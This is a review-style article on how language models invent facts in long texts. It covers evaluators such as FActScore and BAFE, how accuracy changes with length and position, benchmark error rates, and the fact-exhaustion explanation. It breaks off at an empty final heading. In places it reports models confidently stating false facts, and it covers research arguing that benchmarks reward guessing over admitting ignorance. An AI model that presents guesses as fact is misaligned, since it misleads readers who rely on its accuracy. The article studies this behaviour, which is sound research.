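# Invented facts and cultural errors in long texts written by language models, and whether writing in parts reduces them

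## What counts as an error in a long text, and how errors are counted

A large language model is a computer program that produces text after training on a very large body of writing. People use these models to write biographies, encyclopedia-style articles, reports and stories, often hundreds or thousands of words long. The texts tend to mix true statements with equally fluent false ones, which researchers commonly call hallucinations. Since 2023, many researchers have tried to count these errors, explain why they become more frequent as a text gets longer, and find ways of writing that reduce them. One proposal is to generate a long text in separate parts. Judging whether this works depends partly on how errors are measured, because the differences are often only a few percentage points.

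### How a model writes

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the text, and then repeats the computation with the longer text as input. For a prompt x and an output of tokens y₁ to y_T, the probability of the whole output is a product:

P(y₁, …, y_T | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

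The probability of each token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has already written. Suppose a biography has reached the words "She was born in". Places and years now have high probability, and the model will very likely select one of them, whether or not its training data contained anything about this woman's birth. The basic procedure doesn't look the answer up. Once the model has written "1931", that year is part of the input for every later token, and the procedure never goes back to change it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* that a model therefore conditions on more and more of its own text as it writes.

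### False statements and unfaithful ones

A factual error is a false statement about the world. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote that the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009. The researchers marked this date as false. A shorter biography by the same model had given February 2010.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a text says only what its given source supports. If a museum leaflet gives the opening year as 1962 and a model's summary of it gives 1926, the summary is unfaithful. This holds even if the leaflet has a misprint and the museum really did open in 1926.

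In its wide sense, "hallucination" covers any statement that a model presents as true but that is false or unsupported by the source it was given. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *HalluLens* that the word should cover only output that conflicts with the model's input or training data. Under this definition, a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data makes a factual error but does not hallucinate. The distinction matters for remedies because a model trained to refuse when uncertain may hallucinate less without gaining any factual knowledge. It is harder to apply when measuring errors, since outsiders can rarely inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in for it.

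### From a text to a percentage

Most current methods descend from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which splits a text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. The researchers considered even a sentence too large a unit to call true or false. In their data, sentences written by ChatGPT held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces.

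Take an invented biography of an invented person:

*Marta Ilves (1931–2004) was an Estonian botanist. She studied in Tartu. In 1958 she joined the botanic garden in Tallinn, where she catalogued mosses, and in 1972 she won the Aster Medal.*

A language model usually splits the text into facts. The next step is to rewrite each fact so that it makes sense on its own. For example, "she joined the garden" becomes "Marta Ilves joined the botanic garden in Tallinn", because the checker could not otherwise tell who "she" is. Models do the job fairly well. In a manual check of 410 extracted claims, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found one that misreported the text and 13 that a reader could not understand without context.

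The evaluator then looks for evidence in Wikipedia or through a search engine, and a second language model judges whether that evidence supports the fact. Suppose the only evidence on Ilves is an encyclopedia entry.

| Atomic fact | What the entry says | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ilves was born in 1931 | 1931 | supported |
| Ilves died in 2004 | 2004 | supported |
| Ilves was Estonian | Estonian | supported |
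| Ilves was a botanist | botanist | supported |
| Ilves studied in Tartu | Tartu | supported |
| Ilves joined the botanic garden in Tallinn | joined it | supported |
| Ilves joined the garden in 1958 | 1961 | not supported |
| Ilves catalogued mosses there | catalogued mosses | supported |
| Ilves won the Aster Medal | nothing | not supported |
| Ilves won the medal in 1972 | nothing | not supported |

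Factual precision is the share of atomic facts that the evidence supports. With S supported facts out of T in total,

P = S / T = 7 / 10 = 70%.

For a group of texts, researchers average the percentages. Min and colleagues leave out responses in which the model declines to answer. *DAHL* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2024), a test on biomedical questions, also deletes repeated sentences before scoring, so that a model cannot get credit for the same fact twice.

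*VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that VeriScore, a widely used evaluator, extracts about 23 claims from a 14-sentence answer and takes roughly 60 model calls and searches, and about 100 seconds, to check them.

The percentage also depends on how finely the splitter divides the text. In the example, the invented medal counts as two false facts. A splitter that kept "won the Aster Medal in 1972" whole would give 7 out of 9, or 78%, for the same text. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes a real case in which one statement about a museum became four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place". Splitting too finely adds trivial truths to the count. It can also change the meaning. Another example in the paper is the claim that a championship victory "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A checker can confirm the victory and the reputation separately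 without establishing that the victory solidified the reputation. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) addresses such problems by giving the judge the whole sentence and breaking it down only when its structure is complicated.

### Why precision needs a partner

The easiest way to score high precision is to say very little. "Marta Ilves was an Estonian botanist" contains two supported facts and scores 100%. Min and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she came to the throne. Recall, the share of required facts that a text includes, doesn't penalize false statements. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, note that an output can have 100% recall even when 99% of its content is wrong.

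The usual compromise comes from the 2024 work of Jerry Wei and colleagues, who introduced the evaluator SAFE and LongFact, a collection of prompts on 38 topics that call for long answers. It fixes a number K of supported facts that a good answer should reach, and computes

R_K = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2 × P × R_K / (P + R_K), or 0 if S = 0.

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a low value of either pulls it down. Here are three versions of the Ilves biography, scored with two choices of K:

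| Version | Supported / total | Precision | F1@10 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 2 / 2 | 100% | 33% | 18% |
| Short biography | 7 / 10 | 70% | 70% | 47% |
| Long biography | 10 / 20 | 50% | 67% | 50% |

The one-sentence version rightly loses its advantage. But the short biography scores higher than the long one only when K is 10. When K is 20, the long one scores higher, even though half of it is unsupported.

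The ranking of real models can also reverse depending on the measure. On one HalluLens task, Claude 3 Haiku had higher precision than the much larger Llama 3.1 405B (65% against 57%) but a lower F1@32 (58.5% against 62.0%).

Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims across all tested models in each domain, which gave 32 for LongFact and 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object that how much models usually write does not show how much a reader needs. They measure recall against facts drawn from retrieved documents and weighted by importance. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) drops K and reports the number of supported facts alongside precision. This is probably the clearest practice when texts differ in length, because a reader can see both what a method gained and what it left out.

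Neither precision nor F1@K measures whether a supported fact belongs in the text. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained models with five methods that other researchers had designed to improve factuality. One method rewards a model for every supported claim, and 36% of the biographies produced with this method contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the prompt. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers.

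### FActScore, SAFE and BAFE

Research on length repeatedly uses three evaluators. The automatic version of FActScore that Zhao and colleagues tested checks each atomic fact against one retrieved Wikipedia page. SAFE rewrites each fact to be self-contained, discards facts it classifies as irrelevant, and runs five Google queries for each remaining fact. BAFE, which Zhao and colleagues built, first checks facts against a Wikipedia page and runs a single Google query only for those the page does not support.

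To compare them, Zhao and colleagues took 786 atomic facts from 18 biographies written by three models (Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o). They had three annotators with full internet access label every fact, and treated the majority label as correct.

| Evaluator | Agreement with annotators | Facts judged differently | Cost per text | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 69.97% | 236 | $0.02 | under 1 minute |
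| SAFE | 84.48% | 122 | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.31% | 84 | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

FActScore mostly errs by rejecting true facts. A biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty mentioned that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's Wikipedia page confirms this, but FActScore counted it as an error because Flaherty's page does not. It also makes mistakes on facts such as "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which do not name the film. The comparison is slightly unfair to FActScore, since Min and colleagues designed it to measure support in a chosen source, not truth on the whole internet.

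SAFE searches more widely but uses only the snippets on a results page. It rejected the statement that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays because no snippet contained that explicit claim, although several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page support it. It also rejected the correct statement that the film *City of God* had four Academy Award nominations, after its queries kept returning the line "75 wins & 50 nominations". Song and colleagues add that SAFE's relevance filter discards facts worth checking.

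BAFE avoids many of these false alarms, but its design errs towards accepting false facts. The second check examines only facts that failed the first, so it can reverse the rejection of a true fact but can't catch a false one that the first check accepted. BAFE also has no relevance filter. Zhao and colleagues saw no completely irrelevant statements in their data, so omitting the filter is reasonable for plain requests to GPT-4o. Amatya and colleagues' results suggest that omitting it would be unsafe for a model trained to maximise such a score.

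The human labels are also imperfect. All three annotators agreed on 685 of the 786 facts. Some disagreements came from ambiguity (*City of Men* is both a film and a television series) and others from interpretation, such as whether Ramesses III "established the stability of Egypt" by defending it from attack. The team that built BAFE ran the comparison, and all the labelled facts came from biographies, so 89% is best read as BAFE's accuracy on a favourable kind of text.

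### What a difference of two or three points means

An evaluator that misjudges one fact in ten can still measure an average well, if its mistakes in the two directions cancel. The best variants of Min and colleagues' automatic estimator came within two points of the human score although they often misjudged individual facts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general relation. Let θ be the true share of correct items, q₁ the share of correct items that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of incorrect items that it rejects. The expected score is then

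measured score = (q₁ + q₀ − 1) × θ + (1 − q₀).

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, the values in their illustration, the judge scores texts too high when their true score is below 75% and too low when it is above. If the same q₁ and q₀ hold for two texts, the measured gap between them is 0.6 times the true gap. A true difference of five points is then measured as three, and the better text still scores higher.

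Comparisons become unreliable when the judge's error rates differ between the texts. Suppose two texts are both 90% correct, but one contains more obscure facts, for which evidence is harder to find. The judge accepts 92% of the true facts in the ordinary text and 89% in the obscure one, and rejects 70% of the false facts in both. The measured scores are 85.8% and 83.1%, a gap of 2.7 points between equally accurate texts. This is a problem for research on length, because longer texts tend to contain more obscure details.

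Automatic scoring can distort comparisons between systems on real data too. Human annotators scored the factual accuracy of ChatGPT's biographies at 58.3% and that of the search-based system PerplexityAI's at 71.5%, a gap of 13.2 points. One variant of Min and colleagues' estimator gave 58.7% and 61.6%, which reduced the gap to 2.9 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models whose true accuracies on mathematics questions differed by 0.3 points. One judge model's raw verdicts showed a gap of 4.6 points and ranked the two models in the wrong order.

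In a text with 40 atomic facts, one verdict moves precision by 2.5 points, so a difference of two or three points between two texts of that size means nothing. The same difference can be real if it is averaged over hundreds of texts on the same subjects, with the same evaluator and similar kinds of facts. It can't be interpreted across different studies. Amatya and colleagues found that the choices of evidence source, K and judge model each changed the results more than any of the training methods they compared.

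### Thin evidence and local judgement

All these tools check whether they can find support for a statement, not whether it is true. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims with search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and left about 42% undecided. VeriScore counts both contradicted and undecided claims as "unsupported", so many of the errors it counts may be true statements that ten search results did not confirm. One undecided claim was that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. No search result mentioned stuffed tigers and that era together.

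How much this matters depends on the evidence and on how strictly the judge reads it. Jafari and colleagues checked biographies of 183 people against passages retrieved from Wikipedia and found a precision of 13.3% for GPT-4o mini. Zhao and colleagues used a set of the same size from the same benchmark, and their GPT-4o biographies scored above 90% with BAFE. GPT-4o is the stronger model, but most of the gap probably comes from differences in how the two papers checked the biographies.

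Evidence is scarcest for languages and places with little text online. *FactNet* (2026), a database built from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikidata, covers 316 languages. The 71 languages with the largest Wikipedias hold 84.3% of its fact entries, and the 151 with the smallest hold 2.9%. *Multi-FAct* (2024) found that longer non-English Wikipedia articles are more useful for checking, but most are shorter than their English counterparts. A low score for a text about a poorly documented community can therefore reflect the model's errors, gaps in the record, or both. A score can also be too high, because an evaluator will accept an outsider's cliché as supported if the only pages online repeat it.

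Evidence cannot always settle whether something is an error. FActScore relies on three assumptions: that whether a source supports a fact is beyond debate, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they roughly meet these conditions, and warn against using the score for nuanced or debatable matters. Writing about a culture often violates all three assumptions. Neighbouring villages may disagree about how a ritual is performed. A wrong kinship term can make a family scene nonsensical, yet it lowers the score no more than a wrong year does.

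Fiction may contain almost no verifiable claims. Song and colleagues' extractor found 0.03 per sentence in stories by GPT-4, or about one in a story of 34 sentences. Such a tool would not flag a wedding at which the guests wear the colours of mourning, which is why studies of cultural misrepresentation rely on annotators from the culture.

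## How accuracy changes with length and position

The claim that long texts are less accurate can mean three things. A longer text may contain more errors in total, a higher share of its statements may be false, or its later passages may be less accurate than its earlier ones. A model that gets one fact in ten wrong makes two errors in a text of 20 facts and six in a text of 60, although its error rate is the same. The error rate can also rise without any decline towards the end, for example if a request for 500 words leads the model to write in more detail from the first sentence on. Later passages can also be less accurate without making long texts less accurate than short ones. If every text has the same error rate in its first four fifths and twice that rate in its last fifth, texts of 100 and 1,000 words have the same overall error rate.

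Writing a long text in parts doesn't change the number of facts in it, so it can't remove errors that come simply from stating more facts. It could help if models do worse late in a long output. But if accuracy drops near the end of every output, however short, a text written in five parts will have five places where it drops.

### The same subjects at five lengths

Zhao and colleagues tested how length affects the error rate. They asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They varied only the requested length, from about 100 to 500 words in steps of 100, and scored the results with BAFE. In the biographies, factual precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

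These drops look small because most statements are true at every length, but the share of unsupported statements in the biographies rose from 5.5% to 9.5%. If a 500-word biography contains five times as many statements as a 100-word one, it contains between eight and nine times as many unsupported ones, rather than the five times expected from length alone.

The averages also allow a rough estimate of how accurate the added words are:

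words 101 to 200: (200 × 92.2% − 100 × 94.5%) / 100 = 89.9%

words 201 to 500: (500 × 90.5% − 200 × 92.2%) / 300 = 89.4%

The estimate assumes that every hundred words contain the same number of facts, and that the opening of a longer biography is as accurate as the whole of the shorter one. The second assumption is doubtful because the model writes a new text each time and can get wrong a fact that it got right in the shorter version, as it did with the date of Judge Kakru's appointment. The estimate also magnifies measurement errors, so if the 200-word average is off by one point, the figure for the second hundred words is off by two.

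With those reservations, the error rate nearly doubles after the first hundred words, from 5.5% to about 10%, and then hardly changes up to 500. Average accuracy keeps falling as texts get longer because the more accurate opening makes up a smaller share of the text. Zhao and colleagues' separate measurements within single biographies are consistent with this. They found a precision of 97.1% in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second, and 90.8% across all sentences after the first. A typical first sentence gives a person's nationality, profession and date of birth, which are usually the easiest facts to know. GPT-4o's biographies therefore seem to be unusually accurate at the start and fairly even in quality after that. These figures don't show what happens at 2,000 words.

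For the other subjects, the same calculation gives an accuracy of about 96.6% for words 101 to 500. The error rate rises from 1.9% in the first hundred words to about 3.4% in the next four hundred, a similar proportional increase from a much lower starting point.

The experiment varied length for only one model, and Zhao and colleagues warn that models which follow length instructions less well may behave differently. Part of the drop may come from the evaluator, because longer texts tend to contain more of the obscure details that evaluators wrongly reject. A fall of four points is probably too large to be entirely an artefact, but the true fall could be smaller.

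### The chance of a text without errors

A reader who wants to publish a text may care less about its precision than about whether it contains any error at all. Take a text of 60 atomic facts, roughly the number that GPT-4o's biographies contained after their first sentence in one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments. If each fact has a 90.5% chance of being right and errors are independent of one another, the chance that all 60 are right is

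0.905⁶⁰ ≈ 0.0025,

or about 1 in 400. The expected number of errors is 5.7.

Longer texts are less likely to be free of errors mostly because they contain more facts. Even if precision had stayed at the 94.5% of the short biographies, a text of 60 facts would be free of errors only about 3% of the time, compared with about half the time for a text of 12 facts.

Real errors are not independent, mainly because models are far more accurate on some subjects than on others. Suppose that half the biographies are about famous people, with a precision of 99%, and half are about obscure people, with a precision of 82%. The average is again 90.5%, but about 27% of the texts now contain no error, and nearly all of those are about famous people. The figure of 1 in 400 therefore underestimates the share of error-free texts in a mixed collection of subjects, though it is too optimistic for a little-known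 subject.

### Where in a text the errors fall

In *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024) took the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues' annotators had labelled and sorted the sentences into fifths by relative position. The share of unsupported claims rose towards the end. They then used an automatic version of FActScore on about 100 biographies each from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and two Mistral AI models. Precision was generally highest at the start.

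For the two Mistral AI models, Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral Large, precision hardly changed with position, but the number of unsupported claims grew from beginning to end. The later fifths of their biographies must therefore have contained more claims. Some of that increase may come from the rule for sorting sentences into fifths, which places one sentence of a six-sentence biography in the first fifth and two in the last.

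Tu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro relevant passages from Wikipedia. Both models then made far fewer unsupported claims, but the number still rose late in the text. The automatic checks used only Wikipedia, so if models tend to put details that Wikipedia lacks late in a biography, the measured decline in accuracy is larger than the real one.

Researchers can use summaries to study the effect of position with a fixed source, though this measures faithfulness to the source, not truth. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave four models Wikipedia articles of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and asked for short summaries of 100 to 200 words and long ones of up to 30% of the article's length. A language model split each summary into atomic facts. Another model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, scored each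 fact against each piece of the article, and the fact kept its highest score. A result of 0.61 is an average of these scores, not the percentage of facts that were faithful.

Yang and colleagues then cut every summary into five bins of equal length. With F₁ to F₅ as the average scores of the bins, they computed a measure they call sensitivity:

sensitivity = 100 × [(F₁ + F₂ + F₃ + F₄) / 4 − F₅]

A positive value means that the last fifth is less faithful than the text before it. The table gives some of the results for long summaries.

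| Model | Article length (tokens) | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Bin 5 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7,000 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8,000 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 10.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 7,000 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 | −2.3 |
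| Mistral 7B | 8,000 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 5.5 |

Llama's last fifth was the worst, or tied for the worst, at every article length, and its sensitivity ranged from 3.3 to 11.8. Its sensitivity was also positive in collections of scientific papers, medical papers and US government reports. Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini showed a similar decline. Mistral 7B was the exception, with zero or slightly negative sensitivity at six of the eight article lengths, and its first passage was often its weakest. Weak endings are therefore common among these models, but producing text one token at a time doesn't make them unavoidable, since Mistral 7B works that way too.

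Llama's results also show that a text can be less accurate near the end without long texts being less accurate overall. Its long summaries of 8,000-token articles could be eight times as long as those of 1,000-token articles. The average over the five bins was 0.72 for the shortest articles and 0.70 for the longest, with no steady fall in between. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each summary sentence with the source, the longest summaries scored slightly better than the shortest (86.8% against 83.3%). This was not a controlled test of length, because the articles differed from one length to the next and the input grew along with the output.

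The decline at the end of Llama's summaries doesn't follow from the task of summarising, at least for news. To test whether summaries naturally end with less important and less carefully supported material, Yang and colleagues scored human-written summaries of news articles about 2,000 tokens long. The human summaries' scores dipped in the middle and recovered at the end, while Llama's fell below 0.6 in the final segment.

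The scoring method compares each fact with one piece of the source at a time, so it gives lower scores to correct statements that combine several pieces, such as general conclusions. If Llama tends to end with conclusions and the human writers did not, part of the gap comes from style.

### A study that found no rise with length

Zhao and colleagues cite one paper, *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2023), as evidence against a length effect. It concerns models that describe photographs and sometimes mention objects that are not there. For example, a model may wrongly mention grass when describing a photograph that shows sky, because the two often appear together in its training data.

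Zhou and colleagues measured each invented object's position as a fraction of the image description's length, and found that these objects cluster near the end. They repeated the analysis on 5,000 images, on short descriptions by other models, and on two further image collections. The clustering appeared regardless of the description's length. They concluded that joining several short descriptions may not produce a better description.

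That conclusion bears directly on whether writing in parts helps, but the evidence for it is thin. The short descriptions came from different models, such as BLIP-2, so more than length varied. Zhou and colleagues never asked one model to describe the same image at several lengths, which is what Zhao and colleagues did with biographies. The tasks also differ, because a photograph shows a limited number of objects, while a biographer can nearly always add another detail. Both results can be true, because the end of a text may be its weakest part at every length while longer biographies still have a higher error rate than shorter ones.

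### Error rates in newer models

In August 2025, OpenAI published long-form error rates for its GPT-5 models. It reports them separately for models without web search, in *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, and with it, in *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Both use the biography prompts from FActScore and the prompts from LongFact, which has separate sets for concepts and for objects such as people and places. OpenAI describes gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, as the successor to o3.

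*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026), an independent benchmark, reports much less favourable results. It contains 950 difficult questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each model had to answer a question and then two more in the same conversation, with citations for factual claims.

| Model | LongFact concepts | LongFact objects | Biographies | HalluHard |
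|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% / – | 1.1% / – | 5.6% / – | – |
| o3 | 5.9% / 4.5% | 7.9% / 5.1% | 24.2% / 5.7% | – |
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% / 0.7% | 1.4% / 0.8% | 3.7% / 1.0% | 64.8% / – |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | – | – | – | 53.8% / 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | – | – | 60.0% / 30.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | – | 61.9% / – |

Each cell gives the error rate without search and then with it; a dash marks a missing figure. Newer models were not always more accurate. Without search, o3 made about four times as many errors in biographies as the older GPT-4o. A 60-fact biography by gpt-5-thinking would have about a 10% chance of containing no errors without search and 55% with it, again assuming errors are independent.

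The same model, gpt-5-thinking, gets about 1% of claims wrong on LongFact concepts and 65% on HalluHard. Part of the difference comes from the questions, since HalluHard asks about niche matters and LongFact mostly about well-documented ones. Another part comes from how errors are defined. In HalluHard, Fan and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated if the citation is inaccurate or the cited source does not fully support the claim, so a true statement with the wrong year in its citation fails. For programming questions they count whole replies, and one invented function fails a reply. In a check of a little over 120 claims, their automatic judge agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of verdicts about whether a source supported a claim. HalluHard's percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a plain biography is wrong, but are more relevant to a report full of references. Human Progress'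 *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*, which quotes an article in *Nature*, gives a comparable figure of 39% of citations wrong for GPT-5 without internet access.

Search helped most with the references themselves. On research questions, it cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share with content the source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2-thinking, unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. But Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with search on programming questions, as did GPT-5.2-thinking on legal ones.

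Many replies can contain a mistake even when few individual claims are wrong. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that gpt-5-thinking's replies in real conversations contained about seven correct claims on average. It got 4.5% of its claims wrong, and 4.8% of its replies had at least one major error. The corresponding rates for o3 were 12.7% and 22.0%. Aigazine cites OpenAI results for the later GPT-5.2 Thinking on prompts that resemble ChatGPT conversations, where 0.8% of claims were wrong but 5.8% of replies had a major error.

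### Whether the length effect persists

None of these tests varied the length of the answer. Fan and colleagues sampled five claims from each reply, however long it was, which makes the comparison between models fairer but hides any effect of length. Their closest evidence comes from legal questions, where they varied how much reasoning a model did. Between low and high effort, the number of different references in Claude Opus 4.5's sampled claims rose from 734 to 1,073, which suggests more detailed answers, while its error rate barely changed (46.2% and 44.8%). GPT-5.2 also cited more at high effort than with no reasoning, and its error rate fell from 46.4% to 25.7%. More detail did not bring a higher error rate here, but the extra reasoning may have offset any harm from the extra detail, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

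Fan and colleagues also found that errors became more frequent with each turn of a conversation, except in programming, where they became less frequent. Each later turn adds a new question as well as a longer history, so this pattern differs from a decline in accuracy within one text. Later programming questions were often narrower, which may have made them easier.

Other recent work covers related questions. *HalluScore* (2026), a test of Arabic question answering, reports that Claude Opus, whose answers were about 25 words long, gave partly false answers slightly more often than GPT-5, whose answers were about 8 words long. Because these are different models, the result doesn't show whether length caused the difference. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that most of 35 models invented more answers as the documents they were given grew longer, which is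 an effect of input length. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises factual tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, such as SimpleQA Verified, but these use short questions.

Nobody seems to have repeated Zhao and colleagues' experiment on a model released in 2026. On well-documented subjects the effect is probably now small in absolute terms, because a model that gets only about 1% of its claims wrong in long answers can't be losing much accuracy to length. On obscure subjects, where error rates remain high, the effect could still be large.

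## Running out of reliable facts and drifting from the source

GPT-4o's biographies were most accurate in their first hundred words, and longer ones had a higher error rate. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to fact exhaustion. To write 500 words about someone instead of 100, a model has to add details it recalls less reliably, and more of those are wrong.

This explanation fits writing from memory. A model summarising a document doesn't run out of facts in the same way, because they are in its input, so a weak ending in a summary needs another explanation. The model may rely less on the document and more on its own text as the summary grows. The two explanations imply different effects from writing in parts.

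### Facts that appear only once in the training data

Models learn a fact more reliably if their training text repeats it. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, while a retired judge's may appear only in an obituary. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from the number of facts that appear only once in the training text. Their result extends an earlier one by Kalai and Santosh Vempala in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

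The result concerns arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that *The Shining* came out in 1977. No rule determines that year, so a model can only learn it from its training data. However, a model can work out that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 even if its training data never compared the two numbers.

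Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the next such statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of concerning someone who is not among the thousand at all. The model has learned nothing about that person's birthday, and a guess has one chance in 365 of being right. The facts seen once therefore indicate how many facts the model has never seen. The model may well have memorised the 200 themselves. In simplified form, the bound is

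error rate ≥ share of training statements whose fact appears only once − miscalibration − small corrections.

Miscalibration is the gap between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. For birthdays, with a billion training statements, the small corrections come to about one percentage point. If 20% of the statements appear only once, a well-calibrated model should get at least about 19% of birthdays wrong, even if its training text contains no errors.

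Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple language models that chose each item in a list based only on the item before it. They trained each model on 10,000 statements about films, giving the actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. It did not reach 100% partly because miscalibration also rose, which lowers the minimum share of false statements.

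The bound applies to base models, which have learned only to imitate their training text. Further training can teach a model to say "I don't know", and a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise declines to answer would make no such errors. But Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to train models this way. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a guess can only help. They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a stated confidence threshold. A model with probability p of being right then gains from answering only if

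p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which means p > t.

With the confidence threshold t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the model should decline to answer unless it is more than 90% sure. A request for a 500-word biography instead encourages guessing, because the model can meet it by adding plausible details but not by stopping after 200 words.

### From rare facts to long biographies

Larger models also have trouble with rare facts. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public, on multiple-choice questions about people, places and other entities. It compared accuracy on entities whose names appear exactly once in the training text with accuracy on very frequent ones. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

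| OLMo 2 model | Name appears once | Frequent name | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 53.6% | 86.5% | 32.9 points |
| 13B | 60.9% | 87.7% | 26.8 points |
| 32B | 68.2% | 92.2% | 24.0 points |

Writing a biography is harder for a model than these figures suggest, because it doesn't get four options to choose from. Ye and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell from the 7B model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. The classifier scored 84% on the rare entities, and they take this as a sign that the model stores rare facts but often fails to produce them. This is weak evidence at best, because the activity could show that an answer is wrong even if the model doesn't store the right one.

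Whether a model can produce a fact also depends on how the question is worded. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, found that accuracy rises with the frequency of both the entity and the particular name in the question. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when asked about Jack Back, one of Guetta's pseudonyms. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) reports that when Llama 3.1 70B writes whole biographies, it is much less precise about rarely mentioned people than about frequently mentioned ones.

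In Zhao and colleagues' length experiment, the text added to longer biographies was about 90% right, probably because much biographical detail, unlike a birthday, is easy to guess. GPT-4o's longer biography of Judge Kakru added that he completed a law degree and began to practise law, which is true of nearly every judge. It got the year of his appointment wrong, but that is an arbitrary fact and hard to guess. A model that has run short of firm knowledge can therefore write at length in safe generalities, and its errors will tend to be in names, dates and numbers.

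Kalai and colleagues' bound doesn't involve length, so getting from rare facts to fact exhaustion also requires assuming that models start with the facts they have learned better. The high accuracy of opening sentences supports this, but Zhao and colleagues could not see which facts GPT-4o had learned, so they inferred fact exhaustion from its output. A more direct test would use a model whose training text is public and check whether facts late in its biographies are rarer in that text than early ones. The word "exhaustion" also doesn't quite fit the length results, because it suggests a steady decline and they show an early drop followed by a plateau.

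### Does the length of the preceding text matter?

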